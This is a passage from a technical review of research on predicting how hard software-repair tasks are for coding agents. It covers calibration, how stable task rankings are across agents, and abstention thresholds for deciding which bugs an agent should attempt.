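Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how ranking tasks differs from assigning them probabilities. They define a task's difficulty as the share of agents that failed it. Their model, DARE, predicts difficulty from 151 features by summing a separate curve for each. They divided 2,594 tasks into four partitions, trained the model on three and tested it on the fourth.

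| Partition left out of training | Tasks | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Average error in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.621 | 72% | 25.4 points |
| Rest of SWE-bench Lite | 207 | 0.541 | 69% | 19.7 points |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 1,587 | 0.566 | 74% | 12.3 points |
| SWE-bench-Live Lite | 300 | 0.476 | 68% | 14.9 points |

The first three partitions come from the same 12 repositories, so leaving one out doesn't test the model on unseen repositories. SWE-bench-Live Lite has newer issues and includes other projects, such as Keras and Conan. It has the lowest correlation, although its 95% interval, 0.376 to 0.564, overlaps those of the other partitions.

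A gate would probably rank open bugs less well than this, because the four groups of features that account for 74% of the model's total feature importance all rely at least partly on the reference patch or the tests. These groups describe the size of the code change, the tests, the gap between the issue and the solution, and how easily the issue leads to the right files.

The model also needs outcomes from the new partition to set its probability scale. Two agents, SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and SWE-agent with GPT-4o, had attempted the tasks in all four partitions. Lee and colleagues used their results to fit

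log-odds of success = α + βz ± δ,

where z is the log-odds of success from the original prediction. The number α shifts all the predictions up or down, β changes their spread, and δ allows for the difference between the two agents. For one agent there is no δ, and this becomes the Platt scaling described earlier, with a positive slope that keeps the tasks in the same order.

Failure rates predicted from those two agents' results were not always accurate for the other agents. SWE-bench Verified had the best rank correlation of the four partitions but also the largest errors. The median actual failure rate there was 23.8% for tasks predicted at 40% to 60%, and 47.6% for tasks predicted at 60% to 80%. The predictions were too pessimistic, probably because the two agents were weaker than most of the 125 whose results defined difficulty on that benchmark. A team should therefore recalibrate a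 gate with outcomes from the agent it will use.

The smaller errors on the other partitions are hard to judge because Lee and colleagues don't report the error before the adjustment or the error of a constant forecast. In some partitions, the model predicted high failure rates for most tasks. If most of those tasks were hard, a constant forecast might have done nearly as well.

The adjustment used two runs for every task in the new partition, whereas declining a bug saves only one. A team could use fewer runs by running its agent on only a sample of bugs, though the fit would be less precise.

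### Newer agents

Changing the agent seems to affect the ranking of tasks by difficulty much less than it affects their success rates. Lee and colleagues split the 125 agents on SWE-bench Verified into two groups in several ways and calculated each task's failure rate within each group.

| Groups compared | Rank correlation of task difficulty |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later submissions | 0.921 |
| mini-SWE-agent and other scaffolds | 0.914 |
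| Weaker and stronger agents | 0.894 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models in mini-SWE-agent | 0.808 |

Failure rates fell over time, but the tasks hardest for earlier agents were mostly still the hardest for later ones. Some of this stability may come from faulty tests, as with the clustering of repeated runs.

The last comparison has only 12 agents on one side and nine on the other, which may partly explain its lower correlation. The correlations also describe averages over groups of agents, and two individual agents can agree less. The two frameworks that Srinivasan and colleagues compared used the same model and had a correlation of 0.67.

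If the order is stable, a team that upgrades its agent can keep its ranking of bugs but needs a new threshold. Suppose the upgrade multiplies the odds of success by four on every bug. A bug with a 10% chance of success then has a 31% chance, which is above the earlier cost threshold of 29%, but a gate that still used the old probabilities would decline it.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how large this error can be. They chose nine SWE-bench-Live Lite tasks with a predicted failure rate of at least 60% and ran SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on each task 25 times. The agent succeeded in 54.7% of all runs, and in more than 29% of the runs on eight of the nine tasks. This result exaggerates the error somewhat, because the nine tasks came from a set of 118 that had passed checks for faulty tests and unclear descriptions.

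Lee and colleagues tested whether the difficulty model could help choose support for the agent. They gave the agent a tool for finding the faulty code, planning a large change or checking its work, depending on which group of features contributed most to the predicted difficulty. Success rose to 79.6%, with gains on all nine tasks. They did not try giving the agent a mismatched tool, so the gain may come from having any extra tool. Still, a team could respond to a low score by giving the agent more help instead of declining the bug.

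Results from an older agent can also be worse than no information. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this with Thompson sampling, which starts with a probability distribution for each task's success rate and updates it after every attempt. At each step, it draws a possible success rate for every task from these distributions and picks the task with the highest drawn rate relative to its cost.

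They applied the method to the 67,074 runs described above, which come from a Qwen3-Coder agent. The method solved 52.5 tasks when every task started with the same uninformative distribution, but only 46.1 on the same budget when the starting distributions came from SWE-agent runs with Llama-3 models.

The Llama-3 agents failed 83% of their runs, compared with 52% for the Qwen3-Coder agent. The Llama-3 agents had made about 22 attempts per task, and the method counted each as half an observation, so a task with 22 failures started with an expected success rate of 1/13, or 8%, instead of 50%. A task that had become easy could stay near the bottom of the list. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues attribute the loss to differences between the two settings but did not test which difference caused it.

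Using another agent's results worked well when the two agents were more alike. In the earlier replay where this tripled the number of tasks solved, the two models had attempted the same 500 tasks, and their success rates on those tasks had a correlation of 0.863.

### What better agents leave for a gate to gain

As agents improve, a gate based on costs has fewer failures to prevent. The following table covers 200 bugs and uses the earlier costs, with a fix worth 100 and a threshold of 0.29. It assumes normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.72 and correct calibration at each base rate.

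| Base rate | Share of bugs accepted | Gain from attempting all bugs | Gain with the gate | Gain with a perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 200 | 1,700 | 5,100 |
| 50% | 84% | 5,000 | 5,300 | 8,500 |
| 80% | 99.7% | 12,200 | 12,200 | 13,600 |

At a base rate of 80%, the gate accepts nearly every bug and adds almost no value. A perfect gate would still add 1,400, but this score is so weak that it almost never lowers a bug's estimated chance of success from 80% to below 29%.

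The gate remains useful if the team can't review every patch. If the team can review only 50 patches from 200 bugs, the gate would raise the expected number of fixes from 15 to about 27 at a base rate of 30%, and from 40 to about 47 at 80%. It could also become more useful again if the team gives a better agent harder bugs, which would lower the base rate.

As an agent's success rate rises, faulty tests account for a larger share of its recorded failures. This also increases the risk that a gate learns to recognise faulty tests instead of hard bugs.

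### An abstention threshold tested on unseen repositories

Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, tested an abstention threshold on unseen repositories, but for finding files, not repairing bugs. Given a description of a problem or a code change, a search program had to rank the repository's files or decline to return any. The main test had 345 queries with at least one relevant file and 50 with none. In those 50, the problem came from an outside dependency, an external service or user error. A bug gate faces similar cases, where changing the team's own code would not properly fix the problem.

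The program declined a query when the best match scored below a threshold. Qin and Xie divided the repositories into five groups, chose the threshold on four and applied it unchanged to the fifth. They counted a query as a success if it had no relevant file and the program declined it, or if the program accepted it and ranked a relevant file in the top 20.

Abstention lowered the success rate for all three search methods, but it looks better when judged by selective risk, which can be calculated from the published rates.

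| | Word and path matching | Embeddings | BM25, a standard keyword method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate without abstention | 49.9% | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| Success rate with abstention | 29.4% | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Coverage | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Selective risk without abstention | 50% | 51% | 54% |
| Selective risk with abstention | 48% | 36% | 42% |

With embeddings, the gate lowered selective risk by 15 points, so the scores were still somewhat useful on unseen repositories. The success rate still fell because it counts every declined query with a relevant file as a failure, and the gate declined 62% of those queries. Qin and Xie had chosen thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy, which gave the 50 queries without a relevant file as much total weight as the 345 with one. A threshold chosen to maximise the success rate would have declined fewer queries.

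With word and path matching, the gate failed because the score did not distinguish queries that had a relevant file from those that had none. The gate declined 58% of each group, so it separated them no better than a random choice would.

This method had looked useful in an easier test that included 32 queries paired with the wrong repository. The gate declined all 32 but only 34% of the 50 realistic cases, and abstention raised the overall success rate from 46.1% to 49.6%. A team testing a bug gate should likewise avoid adding obviously mismatched reports to its test data.

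### The missing experiment on repair agents

No published study appears to have fixed a repair gate's threshold on some codebases and then reported both its selective risk and coverage on others. The studies of unseen repositories and benchmarks described above report rankings or prediction errors. Qin and Xie tested a threshold for file search rather than repair, and they did not compare its risk on new repositories with its risk on the repositories used to choose it.

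Researchers could run much of the missing experiment on existing data, such as the 67,074 runs from 1,823 repositories:

1. Divide the repositories into three groups. Fit a score on the first, using only information available before a run.
2. Choose thresholds on the second group for a required coverage, a permitted risk and a fixed cost.
3. Apply each threshold unchanged to the third group, and compare its risk and coverage there with those on the second.
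4. Repeat the procedure with tasks divided at random, so that all three groups share repositories. The difference between the two results is the effect of changing codebase.
5. Add 10, 25, 50 and then 100 outcomes from the new repositories, recalibrate each time, and record how quickly the risk returns to its target.

The fourth step would also show how much of the gap between 0.62 and 0.72 comes from familiar repositories. To test a change of agent as well, researchers could fit the gate to one agent's results and evaluate it on a newer agent's.

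The public data have too few tasks per repository to measure risk for most individual codebases. With 3.5 tasks and 25% coverage, a typical repository would have about one accepted task. The experiment could estimate the average risk over many new codebases, but a team wants to know how far the risk in its own codebase might be from that average. Measuring that variation would require at least a hundred attempted bugs per repository, though from fewer repositories.

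The analysis would also have to allow for similarities between bugs in the same repository, because the guaranteed-risk procedure assumes independent cases. If each repository contributes m cases and their outcomes have a correlation of r, then n cases carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.07, the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, spread evenly over 12 repositories, would be worth about 130 independent cases. The same number of tasks at 3.5 per repository would be worth about 425. For a threshold meant to work on new codebases, a researcher would therefore learn more from a few bugs in each of many repositories than from many bugs in a few.
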